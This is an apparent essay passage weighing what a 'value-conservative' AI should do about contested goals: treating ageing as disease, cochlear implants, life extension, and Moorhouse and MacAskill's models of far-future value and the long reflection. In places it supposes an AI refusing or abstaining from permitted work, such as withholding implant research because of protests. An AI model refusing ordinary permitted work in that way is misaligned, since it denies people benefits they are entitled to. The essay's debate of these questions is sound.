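Medical practice does not consistently follow Boorse's account of disease. Doctors diagnose osteoporosis by comparing a patient's bone density with that of young adults, so a woman of 80 can have the disease even if her bones are typical for her age. *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture* uses this case to argue that Boorse's reference classes do not match medical usage. Children with progeria, a rare syndrome, go through something like very rapid ageing and nearly always die by seventeen. Progeria counts as a disease, and *It is time to classify biological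 aging as a disease* asks why the same changes should count as normal in someone 80 years older.

*Should we treat aging as a disease?* argues that a condition can be normal and still be a disease, using an imaginary country called Nofruit, where everybody has scurvy. Its people regard scurvy as natural, so its scientists never look for a cure. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan makes a similar point about colds and tooth decay, which are nearly universal but which nobody considers healthy. He calls ageing a disease because it disables people and serves no evolutionary function.

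Al-Juhany thinks the search for a factual answer fails. De Winter worries that narrow reference groups would be uninformative, but a researcher comparing the health of vegans and meat-eaters needs groups that narrow. Which group is informative depends on what people want to know. If that is right, an AI cannot discover whether ageing is a disease just by learning more biology, because the answer depends partly on human purposes.

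Al-Juhany therefore asks whether calling ageing a disease would do more good than harm. He fears that employers would think even less of older workers, that old people would resign themselves to treatable illness, and that doctors would gain too much authority over old people's lives. He notes that when doctors began to treat menopause as a hormone deficiency, some pressed patients into treatment and dismissed their complaints about side effects. His evidence on employers comes from experiments with made-up job applications, in which candidates who explain a gap in employment by a chronic illness get fewer replies. He admits that nobody knows whether a new label for ageing would have a similar effect.

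His argument about benefits is more convincing. The biologist Judith Campisi studied senescent cells, which stop dividing and release substances that inflame surrounding tissue. They build up with age and raise the risk of cancer and other diseases. Her work helped lead to drugs that clear these cells, and researchers have explored using them to treat osteoarthritis. She never described ageing as a disease in this work, and co-wrote at least one article that denied it was one. An AI could likewise work on these drugs without taking a position on whether ageing is a disease.

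### The fight over one code

Whether ageing is a disease became a practical question when the World Health Organization (WHO) revised its International Classification of Diseases, whose codes doctors put on death certificates and insurers use to settle claims. WHO planned to replace "senility" with "old age" in the eleventh edition, ICD-11. A separate code defined "ageing-related" conditions as the result of "pathological processes". Campaigners in Brazil protested under the slogan "Old age is not a disease".

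Rabheru, Byles and Kalache took part in the campaign they describe in *How “old age” was withdrawn as a diagnosis from ICD-11* (2022). They feared that doctors would record old age as the diagnosis and miss treatable conditions. After a meeting in October 2021, WHO replaced "old age" with "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity" and changed "pathological" to "biological". According to the paper, WHO had never meant to call ageing a disease.

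People who want drugs against ageing were divided. Fight Aging!'s *Further Wrangling Over the Definition of Aging as a Disease* (2022) included the complaint that the ICD-11 code was hardly new, since the previous edition already had one for deaths with no other identifiable cause. But the International Longevity Alliance's *Aging is a medical target in ICD-11 with 2 codes* welcomed the new phrase as better for designing treatments with measurable effects. It also noted that "ageing" was still one of the terms that lead to the code.

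So a group that wants medicine to attack ageing and campaigners who deny that ageing is a disease could both accept the same wording. They had been arguing mostly about how doctors treat old people. The wording still matters because codes help decide what insurers pay for. That makes it a dispute about how to divide resources, which WHO, governments and insurers have to settle because laboratory research can't.

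### When the patients disagree that they are ill

Ageing happens to everyone who lives long enough, whereas deafness affects a minority, and some deaf people have denied that they need a cure. A cochlear implant is an electronic device that stimulates the hearing nerve. The US Food and Drug Administration approved one in 1985 for adults who had lost their hearing after learning to speak, and in 1990 for children aged two to seventeen. The National Association of the Deaf's *Cochlear Implants in Children* (1991) opposed the approval for children, and the association accused the agency of failing to consult organisations of deaf people.

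By 1993 more than 1,700 children had implants, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993), which quoted the association's condemnation of "invasive surgery on defenseless children". The association objected partly because it thought the devices were experimental and partly because it disagreed with the goal of curing deafness. Many deaf people share a sign language and a culture, and Swanson (1997) reported in *Cochlear implants* that some of them said they did not need to be "cured". The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has defended a general version of this view, arguing that a disability is a "mere difference" and that much of the disadvantage comes from how society is arranged.

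An unsigned list of objections in Deaf-Info's *Cochlear Implants* counts the implant among the "simple life enhancements" that do not justify an operation. Hearing doctors saw it as a treatment. An AI that asked both sides whether the implant was treatment or enhancement would have got different answers, because the label depended on the values in dispute.

Cochlear implants for adults were much less controversial. The Canadian Association of the Deaf says it has no concern with deaf adults who choose implants for themselves, and accepts that the devices may help some of them. Its concern is young children, who cannot choose. But waiting until they are old enough to decide would lose much of the benefit, because spoken language comes most easily in the first years of life.

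Somebody therefore has to decide for the child, usually a hearing parent who has never known a deaf person well. Christiansen and Leigh (2004), in *Children with cochlear implants*, describe parents with very little experience or knowledge to rely on. The surgeon John Niparko, commenting on their study, wanted factual information to cross the "cultural divide" between the two sides. An AI could help without making the choice itself, for example by telling parents what implants have done for similar children and what deaf adults say about their lives.

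The dispute has also narrowed. The association approved a new position in 2000, and Gallaudet University's *Invention of the cochlear implant fans flames of debate on both sides* quotes its support for good schooling for deaf children, "implanted or not". If an AI in 1990 had refused to work on implants because of the protests, it would also have withheld them from adults who had lost their hearing and wanted them.

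### Would a much longer life be good?

Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics under George W. Bush, made one of the best-known cases against seeking immortality in *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, published in the magazine First Things in 2001. *Extreme Prolongevity or the Dilemma of Vampires*, published there in 2009, restates his points that people rank their pursuits and take them seriously because their time is limited, and that gradual frailty makes death easier to accept. It adds that people would find death even harder to accept if it stopped being inevitable.

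Kass's council applied similar reasoning to medicine in general in *Beyond Therapy* (2003). It warned that future anti-ageing medicine would treat the whole of a healthy human life "as a condition to be healed". Its other concerns included respect for "the given", "unnatural" means, and threats to a person's identity. Michael Sandel, a philosopher on the council, developed the point about the given in *The Case against Perfection*. He argued that parents who design their children lose the ability to accept them as gifts, and that people who see their talents as purchases will feel less solidarity with the unlucky.

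Bernard Williams gave a different argument in 1973, based on a Czech play about Elina Makropulos, who has been 42 years old for three hundred years thanks to an elixir. She has become cold and bored, and she finally refuses to drink the elixir again. Williams argued that people go on living for the sake of certain deep desires, such as the desire to finish a book or raise a child. In an endless life, a person with a fixed character would eventually exhaust those desires. If her character changed enough to give her new ones, it would be unclear why she should now look forward to that future.

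Williams's argument is about living forever, so it gives little reason to reject living to 150. He also thought that death usually comes too early. If he is right about boredom, the remedy is to let people stop extending their lives. John K. Davis, who defends life extension in his book *New Methuselahs*, told Ottsjo (2024), in *LEVITY podcast 6 prof John K. Davis*, that turning it down would be a little like choosing lifelong celibacy. A society can include both people who extend their lives and people who decline to.

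Kass's claim is harder to answer this way, because he thinks a longer life would change what everyone values. Bioethics Today's *Living Forever as Leon Kass* argues that he assumes what he needs to prove, that a technology which lets people be human for longer makes them less human. Average lifespans have risen greatly since 1900 without any obvious loss of seriousness. This is an imperfect test of his claim, though, because people who reached adulthood in 1900 could already hope for old age, so adult lives have lengthened less than the averages suggest.

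Harris, who proposed the emergency-room test, points out that doctors who save a life only postpone a death. If it is good to postpone death by ten years with heart surgery, he sees no reason why an anti-ageing drug that does the same should be bad. Nick Bostrom made the same case in a fable that represents ageing as a dragon that eats ten thousand people every day. The people invent wise-sounding reasons to accept the dragon, and regret them once they learn they could have killed it sooner.

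Bostrom and Toby Ord also proposed a "reversal test" for such debates. Someone who thinks a 150-year lifespan would be too long should say whether 40 years would be better than 75. If not, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present length were just right, and the objection may come from attachment to what is familiar. The test only shifts the burden of proof, since a critic can still answer that pensions, careers and families have grown up around present lifespans, so a large change in either direction would be disruptive.

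Longer life could harm other people by letting powerful people keep their positions indefinitely. Death has so far limited how long any dictator can rule, and one who lived to 150 could rule for a century. Fixed terms of office would help, but dictators are unlikely to adopt them. Still, heart surgery also keeps dictators alive, and nobody withholds it from the public for that reason.

The other worry is that the rich would get extra decades and the poor would not. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) reports that the founder of a longevity clinic promises clients early access to new technology, including a blood filter that he says removes spreading cancer cells. Harris answers this worry by noting that hospitals give kidney transplants to some patients even though they cannot treat everyone. That argument justifies unequal access during a shortage better than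 it justifies a lasting gap, which could let one class collect wealth and office over several ordinary lifetimes. Davis would require people who take up life extension to limit how many children they have, to keep the population from growing too fast. Agar, in a review of Davis's *New Methuselahs*, thinks Davis plays down the possible harm to society.

These social worries are about how the benefits are shared and what consequences follow, and laws can address them while the research continues. Only Kass, the council and Sandel give reasons to think the goal itself may be wrong. A value-conservative AI cannot dismiss their arguments just because it estimates that the benefit is large.

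### If every step is small

A defender of life extension may reply that the AI cannot separate disputed goals from agreed ones. Almost everyone wants to cure heart disease. Drugs that clear senescent cells might be used to treat arthritis, then to treat frailty, and then to prevent both in healthy 60-year-olds. Each step is small, but by the end doctors would be slowing ageing. Izaks and Westendorp, in *Towards a conceptual framework of the relation between ageing and disease*, doubt that a normal ageing process exists apart from the processes that cause disease in later life. Ageing and chronic disease both develop slowly from accumulated damage.

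The premise is plausible, but it doesn't follow that an AI that cures disease must also pursue enhancement and longer life. People can tell noon from midnight even though there is no exact moment when day becomes night. Similarly, an AI could treat clear diseases, leave clear enhancements alone, and ask people about the cases in between. But there may be many such cases. If much of the illness of old age comes from the mechanisms of ageing, a rule against slowing ageing could block work on arthritis and cancer and lead to the loss of many life-years.

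An AI that judges drugs by their uses may not need to know where treatment ends and enhancement begins. It can develop an arthritis drug because patients want relief. If tests suggest that the drug also slows ageing, the AI can report this and let regulators decide whether healthy people may take it. Patients with arthritis would not have to wait for that contested decision. This approach is close to Arbital's suggestion for a cancer cure with large side effects.

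This works less well when ageing itself is the target, because somebody has to decide to start. Amodei notes that ageing plays out over decades, and that researchers will need reliable biological markers of it to test drugs faster. Without those markers, a trial might take twenty years. A society could hold the debate during a trial on willing volunteers, just as it could debate who pays for a cancer drug. People who reject the goal would object even to the trial, but agreeing to test a drug commits a society to much less than agreeing to use it.

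Small steps can mislead in the other direction as well. The President's Council thought the impulse behind research on slowing ageing was implicitly limitless. Suppose an AI repeatedly asks people whether they would like one more year of life, and they always say yes. Today someone who works from 20 to 65 and dies at 75 works 4.5 years for each year of retirement. After 75 such steps, with the same retirement age, that person would work for 45 years and be retired for 85. Together the steps would ruin the pension system unless people worked much longer, even though no single step would. Amodei expects longer, healthier lives to ease the strain on public pensions, but that also seems to depend on people working longer, which many would fight. An AI that asks permission one year at a time should therefore also tell people where the steps are leading.

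## The case that most of the value lies in disputed choices about the far future

Curing disease and slowing ageing would improve lives much like those people lead today. But if humanity survives, its future could last for billions of years and spread far beyond Earth. Some philosophers think that nearly all the value at stake lies in how people use that future, and that it depends on how they answer disputed questions, such as how large the population should be and what rights digital minds should have. If these philosophers are right, an AI that ended disease and poverty but stayed out of those questions would deliver only a small fraction of the possible good.

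Moorhouse and MacAskill make the fullest case for this view in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), part of a series of essays from the research group Forethought. They argue that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one humanity could achieve, and that even a rich, free and peaceful future can fall outside that range.

### Measuring a future by a gamble

To say that one future is twice as good as another, they need a unit, and they build one from gambles. Extinction gets a value of 0. The best feasible future gets a value of 1, and they define it as one at least as good as 99.99% of the ways things could go. Any other future *F* has the value *p* if having *F* for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise:

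$$v(F) = p \quad \text{when} \quad F \sim \big(p \cdot \text{best},\ (1-p) \cdot \text{extinction}\big)$$

A "mostly great" future is worth more than 0.5, and a "eutopia", or near-best future, is worth more than 0.9. A future worth 0.1 may still be far better for everyone in it than the present world is.

If a pleasant, prosperous future is worth less than 0.5 on this scale, then a coin toss between the best feasible future and human extinction is better than the prosperous future for certain. Most people would recoil from that coin toss. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious, so their other arguments have to outweigh the intuition against it. The scale only ranks outcomes, so someone could accept the ranking and still think that nobody has the right to toss the coin.

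### A happy world with something wrong in it

Their main example is common-sense utopia, a future in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. An AI that provided health and plenty would take humanity a long way towards this world.

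The inhabitants of a flawed future might not notice what is wrong with it. For example, it might have the wrong number of people. Population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares populations of different sizes, offers several incompatible ways to judge this. Suppose the same resources could support either 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each or 10 trillion people with a wellbeing of 5 each. The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing, so it rates the larger population five times better. A critical-level view subtracts a threshold from each person's wellbeing before adding it up. With a threshold of 10, the smaller population scores 9 trillion and the larger one scores minus 50 trillion, which is worse than an empty universe. People could agree on every fact about the two populations and still disagree about which is better.

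Common-sense utopia could also go wrong in how it treats digital minds, even if they do not suffer. People might own them, and some philosophers think it is wrong to own a being with moral status even if it enjoys its work. If digital minds could instead vote and multiplied quickly, they would soon outvote humans, and someone who sees special worth in human values might think almost everything had been lost.

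People might also have the wrong idea of a good life. Hedonists think only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter. A second view is that it is good for people to get what they want, and a third adds goods such as knowledge and friendship. Today all three views lead to similar choices, because health and money help with almost anything. But a civilisation that could design new minds could fill the world with blissful beings who have no friends and understand nothing. A hedonist might call that ideal, while people who hold the other two views might call it a disaster.

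Finally, people could divide up space badly. The first settlers might capture nearly all the resources humanity will ever reach, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think AI-driven industrial growth could bring this about within years or decades. Under a first-come, first-served rule, a few people could end up owning whole galaxies. If everyone got an equal share, many galaxies could go to people who would waste them. Some environmentalists would prefer to leave most of the universe untouched, which others would regard as the greatest waste.

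Most moral views imply that serious flaws of this kind are common. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, environmentalists to the destruction of species, and socialists to extreme inequality. These examples are good evidence that a rich world can contain what many people consider a moral catastrophe, but weaker evidence that a single flaw removes most of a world's value, since people can deplore something about the world and still think it is mostly good.

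### Multiplying instead of adding

One flaw could cost that much if the value of a future works like a product. Happiness, freedom and diversity may each need the others, so that a world of happy, free clones would be far from ideal, and so would a diverse world of happy drones. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, the value of the future is the product of *N* independent factors, each drawn evenly from between 0 and 1:

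$$V = x_1 \times x_2 \times \dots \times x_N, \qquad E[V] = \frac{1}{2^N}$$

With five factors that each average 0.5, the average future is worth 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. In the collected series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) illustrates how one low factor can make the whole product small with the numbers 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but have a product of 0.021.

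The table gives results from the same model for other numbers of factors. The last column shows how many futures are at least half as good as one at the 99.9th percentile.

| Factors | Average future | Median future | 99.9th percentile | At least half as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.009 | 0.48 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.05 | 0.4% |

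Uncontested work is still valuable in this model, because it multiplies everything else. If health and wealth are two of the five factors and an AI raises both to 0.95, the average future improves from 0.03 to 0.11. But almost nine-tenths of the possible value still depends on the other three factors. The formula for forgone benefit in the first section cannot represent this, because it adds domains.

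If the AI abstains from the three contested factors, people will settle them, well or badly, rather than leave them to chance. The value lost by abstaining is therefore only the difference in value between the answers people give and the ones the AI would have given. People who disagree about which answers are better will also disagree about whether that difference is a loss.

The numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The factors may not be independent, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also divide up space sensibly. If all five factors rose and fell together, the average future would be worth 1/6 instead of 1/32, and about 13% of futures would be at least half as good as the one at the 99.9th percentile. If the factors were independent but never fell below 0.5, the average would be 0.24. Nobody has measured any of this, so the model shows only how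 a good future could be fragile.

The factors also can't be negative, although some futures could be worse than extinction, such as one that spread animal suffering across many galaxies. Allowing negative factors would not fix the model, because two of them would multiply to a positive value. The possibility of terrible futures strengthens the case for caution, since an AI that acted on a wrong answer could do much worse than waste an opportunity. MacAskill's series focuses on making good futures better, but he tentatively gives bads such as suffering 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods.

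### Fussy and easygoing views

The model leaves open how many futures come close to the best one by the standards of actual moral views. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "fussy" if very few futures come close by its standards, say under 1% of those likely to happen without a serious effort to aim for the best, and "easygoing" if many do.

Linear views, such as classical utilitarianism, are fussy. They hold that twice the resources can produce twice the value, however much value already exists. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. A society that reached the other galaxies could still fall far short, because the best uses of resources may be many times better than ordinary good ones. As evidence, the essay cites a survey in which more than half of respondents called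 their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but this is weak support for a claim about all the ways a galaxy's resources could be used.

On a bounded view, there is a limit to how good things can get, so a modest civilisation might come close to it. But if the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. A short enough piece of any smooth curve looks straight, so within that small range the view behaves like a linear one and is just as hard to satisfy.

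The limit could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. The result then depends on how people combine good and bad things. Suppose they score the two separately and symmetrically, with a limit on each, and that common-sense utopia, which fits around one star, reaches half of the upper limit. One star system's worth of bad things then reaches half of the lower limit. A civilisation spread over every reachable star would contain that much bad if one part in 10²² of its resources went to bad ends. Even with a perfect score for the good, its total would be at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it would not be mostly great.

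Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit makes the view easygoing, since a large civilisation can contain a lot of bad and still come close to the limit. But it implies, oddly, that a future with a million galaxies of goods and a million galaxies of equally weighty bads is worth nothing, yet adding a single common-sense utopia would make it mostly great. If there is no lower limit, the view can also favour extinction, because a small chance of an enormous catastrophe can outweigh a large chance of a near-best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only a narrow and not very plausible class of views is easygoing.

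People who feel sure that common-sense utopia is mostly great can keep that view despite these results. They could say that nobody has found the right formula for it yet. The odd results come from cases with a million galaxies of suffering, which people have little practice judging, and it is not obvious that a judgement about those cases should overrule one about a happy world of a hundred billion people.

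### People alive now, and doubts about the scale

Some people care mainly about those who already exist and do not think that adding happy people to the universe makes it better, so the 20 billion galaxies hardly matter to them. They care most about whether people now alive get long, healthy and secure lives, and people agree on much of that. Others mainly want humanity to last and to carry on what it values, which might take only a few planets. Both groups still face some disputes. Digital minds, once they exist, are existing beings with a claim to good treatment, and people who want humanity to last may disagree about how far it can change and still be humanity.

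These quantities may also be meaningless. The gamble scale assumes that of any two futures, either one is better or they are equally good, but Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that on some moral views, not every pair of futures can be compared. Someone who cannot say whether a wise civilisation would be better than a blissful one, even after learning all the facts, has no probability *p* to give. A value-conservative AI would abstain in such cases.

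Even people who can estimate a future's value on each moral view have trouble combining the estimates. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, a person gives equal credence to three views. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on one view, which sets no limit on value, and 0.8 on each of the other two, so the average is about 0.53. But the average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views, and Moorhouse and MacAskill call that assumption arbitrary.

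To show how much the method of comparing views matters, they consider two policies. A cautious policy has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of eutopia and extinction. An ambitious policy has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. When they scale the three views so that the gap between extinction and the best future is the same on each, the ambitious policy comes out far worse than extinction. When they scale them so that values vary equally widely on each, the two policies come out almost level. When they compare the views in pairs, the ambitious policy comes out much better than the cautious one. Any estimate of the share of value that lies in disputed choices therefore depends on a method that is itself disputed.

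Whether reducing extinction risk or improving the future matters more depends on how good the future would otherwise be. MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would then add 2% of the best future's value (0.2 × 0.1), while making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72% (0.8 × 0.9). If common-sense utopia is the likely result and is worth 80% of the best future, each would add 16%.

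### What a delay costs

Even if most of the value lies in disputed choices about the far future, people may not have to make them soon. Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gives a reason to think that a delay would lose relatively little of that value, although the paper begins with a calculation that seems to suggest the opposite. Bostrom estimated that the stars in our part of the universe could power enough computers to support about 10³⁸ simulated human lives per century, so each century before people settle those stars loses that many possible lives. Counting only biological humans, he estimated 10²³.

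Galaxies last for billions of years. A 10-million-year delay uses up 1% of a billion-year future, whereas a catastrophe destroys all of it. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point. By the same arithmetic, a thousand-year debate about how to use the galaxies would reduce their value by about a millionth.

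This reasoning does not appeal to someone who cares mainly about people alive today, many of whom would die during a long delay. But such a person mostly wants medical advances, and a value-conservative AI could pursue most of those without waiting. Life extension is the difficult exception, because people dispute whether it is a good goal, and those who want it for themselves can't wait a century for an answer.

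The claim that only a narrow range of futures is good therefore gives an AI little reason to act on its own answers to contested questions. If nearly every answer is badly wrong, one that nobody has examined probably is too. People with fussy views have the most to gain from getting the answer right, and they stand to lose the smallest share of the total value by waiting.

### The long reflection

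Some philosophers propose using the waiting time to work out what is ultimately of value. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, quotes a Global Priorities Institute research agenda that describes civilisation doing this for "perhaps tens of thousands of years". Toby Ord suggests centuries or more. He would have humanity first make itself safe from existential catastrophe, then reflect, and only then act. He counts genetic improvement of human biology among the steps that might be irreversible, so some forms of enhancement would also have to wait.

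The economist Robin Hanson attacked the proposal in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021). Ordinarily, he argues, small local choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require much stronger global coordination than preventing a nuclear war, and would amount to a world government. People would also get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. The reflection might never end if a small group could veto any proposal to end it.

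Some participants in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that even a permanent reflection would be better than extinction or a future without anything people now value. One pointed out that human societies changed very little for most of history. Another argued that a reflection lasting many centuries may reach its conclusions too late to affect the most dangerous technologies, including advanced AI, which will probably arrive within a century or two.

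Hanson's criticism is strongest against a freeze on all irreversible change. He allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to consider especially important decisions. A ban on claiming other star systems, with an expiry date, would fit that description, since few organisations can launch into space and daily life would continue as before. The expiry date would also partly address his worry about vetoes, because a small group could not keep the ban in place just by blocking its repeal. *For A Deep Reflection* defends a similarly modest delay, in which people wait for better decision-making, with help from AI, before making choices of cosmic importance.

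MacAskill now prefers the broader idea of viatopia, which he defines in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) as an intermediate stage at which society is heading for a near-best future even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares a society at this stage to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but knows that a good education will keep options open. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. These are a society's version of Rawls's primary goods, and a value-conservative AI could help with most of them.

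The other items on MacAskill's list are more difficult: collective deliberation in which better arguments win over time, and decisions that help people achieve what they value. Somebody has to design those procedures, and people who expect to lose under one design will prefer another. In the Effective Altruism Forum replies to *What sort of post superintelligence society should we aim*, the discussion quickly returned to who gets how much. One commenter proposed well-regulated markets as a neutral route to a good future. Another replied that a market can be efficient while one person does very well and eight billion live in misery, so any good result would depend on redistribution.

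### Would people come to agree?

Waiting is worthwhile only if people will eventually choose better than they would now. That could happen if they come to agree, or if they still disagree but strike a bargain. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, argues that agreement is unlikely but that bargaining is more promising.

The essay's case against convergence applies to the argument from health and plenty. People with different aims can agree on wanting medicine and money because both are useful for almost any aim. Once everyone has enough of them, that reason to agree is gone, and people start to pursue what they value for its own sake. Two walkers who leave the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whichever way they go, but they may be very far apart after a hundred miles. If this is right, present agreement is a good guide to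 the early benefits of AI but a very poor guide to the late ones.

Past moral progress gives only limited reassurance. Slaves, women and workers campaigned for themselves, but factory-farmed animals and people who do not yet exist cannot, and people could design digital minds never to complain. AI advisers could correct the factual mistakes and bad reasoning that may account for much of today's disagreement. But people who start from different values could still disagree without making any mistake, and some would not want to act on what they learned.

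Wealth may not make people much more generous either. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion and could earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but give away only about $50 billion each year, or 6% of that income. Many of them have already met nearly all their material wants. This is evidence against the hope that abundance will turn slight goodwill into large gifts, although people much richer than today's billionaires might behave differently.

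People with different values can still trade. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy. Both groups would then get almost everything they want. The majority would give up very little because its wants have a limit. An AI could help arrange such a bargain without deciding who is right, because it would only need both groups' consent.

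Bargains are harder when both sides hold linear views. If two such groups each control half of all resources, each can achieve about half of what it wants. They can do better only if one use of resources serves them both. Suppose one group cares about bliss and the other about wisdom. They might agree to create beings who have both. If each group considered those beings 80% as good as the ones it would have created alone, each would get 80% of the value of its best possible future instead of 50%. Such overlap becomes unlikely when the groups' goals are more exacting.

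Threats could spoil the bargaining. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless a person who does care hands over resources. Even a few such threats, if carried out, could outweigh a great deal of good on views that give extra weight to suffering. A society could try to ban threats, but Forethought doubts that everyone would accept a ban.

MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of the best feasible one. The arguments in this essay raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. These are one philosopher's judgements, but even this leading proponent of the narrow-target view thinks trade and reflection improve the prospects considerably.

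### When waiting is itself a choice

Waiting keeps a question open only if nobody else closes it in the meantime. Let $q_0$ be the expected value of deciding now, $q_1$ the expected value of deciding after *t* years, and *h* the yearly chance that somebody closes off the good options for good. If we ignore the small cost of the delay itself and count a closed option as worth nothing, waiting is better when

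$$q_1 (1-h)^t > q_0$$

Suppose that deciding now is worth 0.1 and that *h* is 0.1% a year. A hundred years of reflection is worthwhile if it raises the value of the decision above 0.11. A thousand years would have to raise it above 0.27. Ten thousand years could not be worthwhile, because the chance that the options survive is less than one in 20,000. These numbers are invented, but they show that the risk of losing the options matters much more than the length of the delay.

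Ord's plan deals with this by making humanity safe before the reflection begins, which would bring *h* close to zero. The Effective Altruism Forum's article *Long reflection* records the objection that people would have to make many of the postponed decisions to become safe. For instance, if safety requires a world authority, people have to settle who runs it and what it may forbid, which are among the most contested questions.

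On some questions, society has to follow some policy even while people are still debating the answer. If companies create digital minds and treat them as property while philosophers debate their status, those minds are property in practice. Refusing to create them is also a policy, but it is easier to reverse because people can create them later. When a value-conservative AI has to leave a question open, it matters whether the temporary arrangement would be hard to undo.

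The terms of a bargain can also get worse with time. Today many people would give up a claim on a distant galaxy in return for a comfortable life. Forethought points out that once they are very rich, they will no longer be tempted by the goods they wanted most urgently, and may hold out for the galaxies. If a few people gain most of the power while everyone else is still debating, nobody else may have enough power to bargain with them.

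The AI's uncontested work can bring the deadline forward. Almost everyone wants cheap energy, better robots and automated factories, but somebody would also need these to start claiming other star systems. Even an AI that refused to launch the probes could make them affordable for a less scrupulous company. It could reduce that risk by telling governments, well before the factories were ready, roughly when the first claims would become possible and which decisions they would have to make by then.

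## Life-table and economic estimates of what caution would cost

Demographers have long counted life-years, each of which is one year of life for one person. Life-years give a rough way to compare medicine that almost everyone wants, such as a cure for cancer, with medicine that people dispute, such as rejuvenation, which would return an old body to a youthful state. If a value-conservative AI cured diseases but left rejuvenation alone, how many of the possible life-years would people still get?

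### Removing one cause of death

A life table follows an imaginary group of newborns, usually 100,000, and applies this year's death rate for each age until all of them have died. Their average age at death is the life expectancy. A cause-deleted life table repeats the calculation as if one cause of death did not exist. If a person has a chance *p* of surviving an age interval, and cancer accounts for a share *s* of the deaths in it, the chance of surviving without cancer is

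$$p^{\,1-s}$$

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people aged 80 die within five years, 60 of them from cancer. The survival rate is 0.7, and a cure for cancer would raise it to 0.7 to the power 0.8, or about 0.752. About 52 of the 60 would be alive at 85, and the other eight would have died of something else. The 52 survivors would then face the higher death rates of people in their late eighties.

*In Search of Methuselah* (Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel, 1990) reports such calculations using American death rates from the 1980s. Eliminating cancer would have added a little over three years to life expectancy at birth, and so would eliminating ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply. Cancer, diabetes and diseases of the heart and circulation together caused most deaths, but eliminating all of them would have added only about 15 years.

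The gain is small because adult death rates double roughly every eight years of age. A set of cures that halved the death rate at every age would give a 60-year-old the death rate of someone aged 52, so it would add about eight years of life. More generally, removing a share *s* of deaths at every age adds roughly

$$8 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right) \text{ years}$$

| Share of deaths removed at every age | Years added |
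|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 75% | 16 |
| 90% | 27 |
| 99% | 53 |

Olshansky and his colleagues estimated that curing the major degenerative diseases would cut overall mortality by 75%. For a cut of that size, the rule gives 16 years, which is close to their result.

Curing several diseases also adds more years of life than the sum of the gains from curing each alone. If two diseases each cause a quarter of deaths, curing either one adds 3.3 years, but curing both adds eight, because people saved from the first no longer die of the second. An AI that avoided a few disputed treatments for common diseases would therefore give up more years of life than separate estimates for each treatment suggest.

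The method assumes that causes of death are independent, but they often aren't. A smoker cured of lung cancer still has damaged arteries, so the gain from curing lung cancer alone is probably smaller than the table's estimate. The American figures also understate what medicine could do in poor countries, where life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower than in the richest countries. A child saved from malaria may gain 60 years or more, and saving her doesn't require the AI to take a position on ageing.

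In rich countries, the easy gains in life expectancy seem to be running out. Olshansky and three colleagues (2024), in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*, found that life expectancy in the longest-lived countries has risen more slowly since 1990. They thought that more than 15% of women and 5% of men were unlikely to reach 100 unless medicine could markedly slow ageing itself. This forecast is based on past trends, which AI could break, but only by changing how people age.

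### Forty years, sixty or fourteen hundred

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives numerical estimates for both possibilities. It is mostly about when to launch superintelligence, but it has to start with an estimate of what people would gain.

He assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left without superintelligence. This is the rounded difference between global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30. He supposes that with rejuvenation, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country for life. That rate is between 0.05% and 0.08% a year. At a constant rate, life expectancy is one divided by the rate, so 0.07% gives about 1,400 years.

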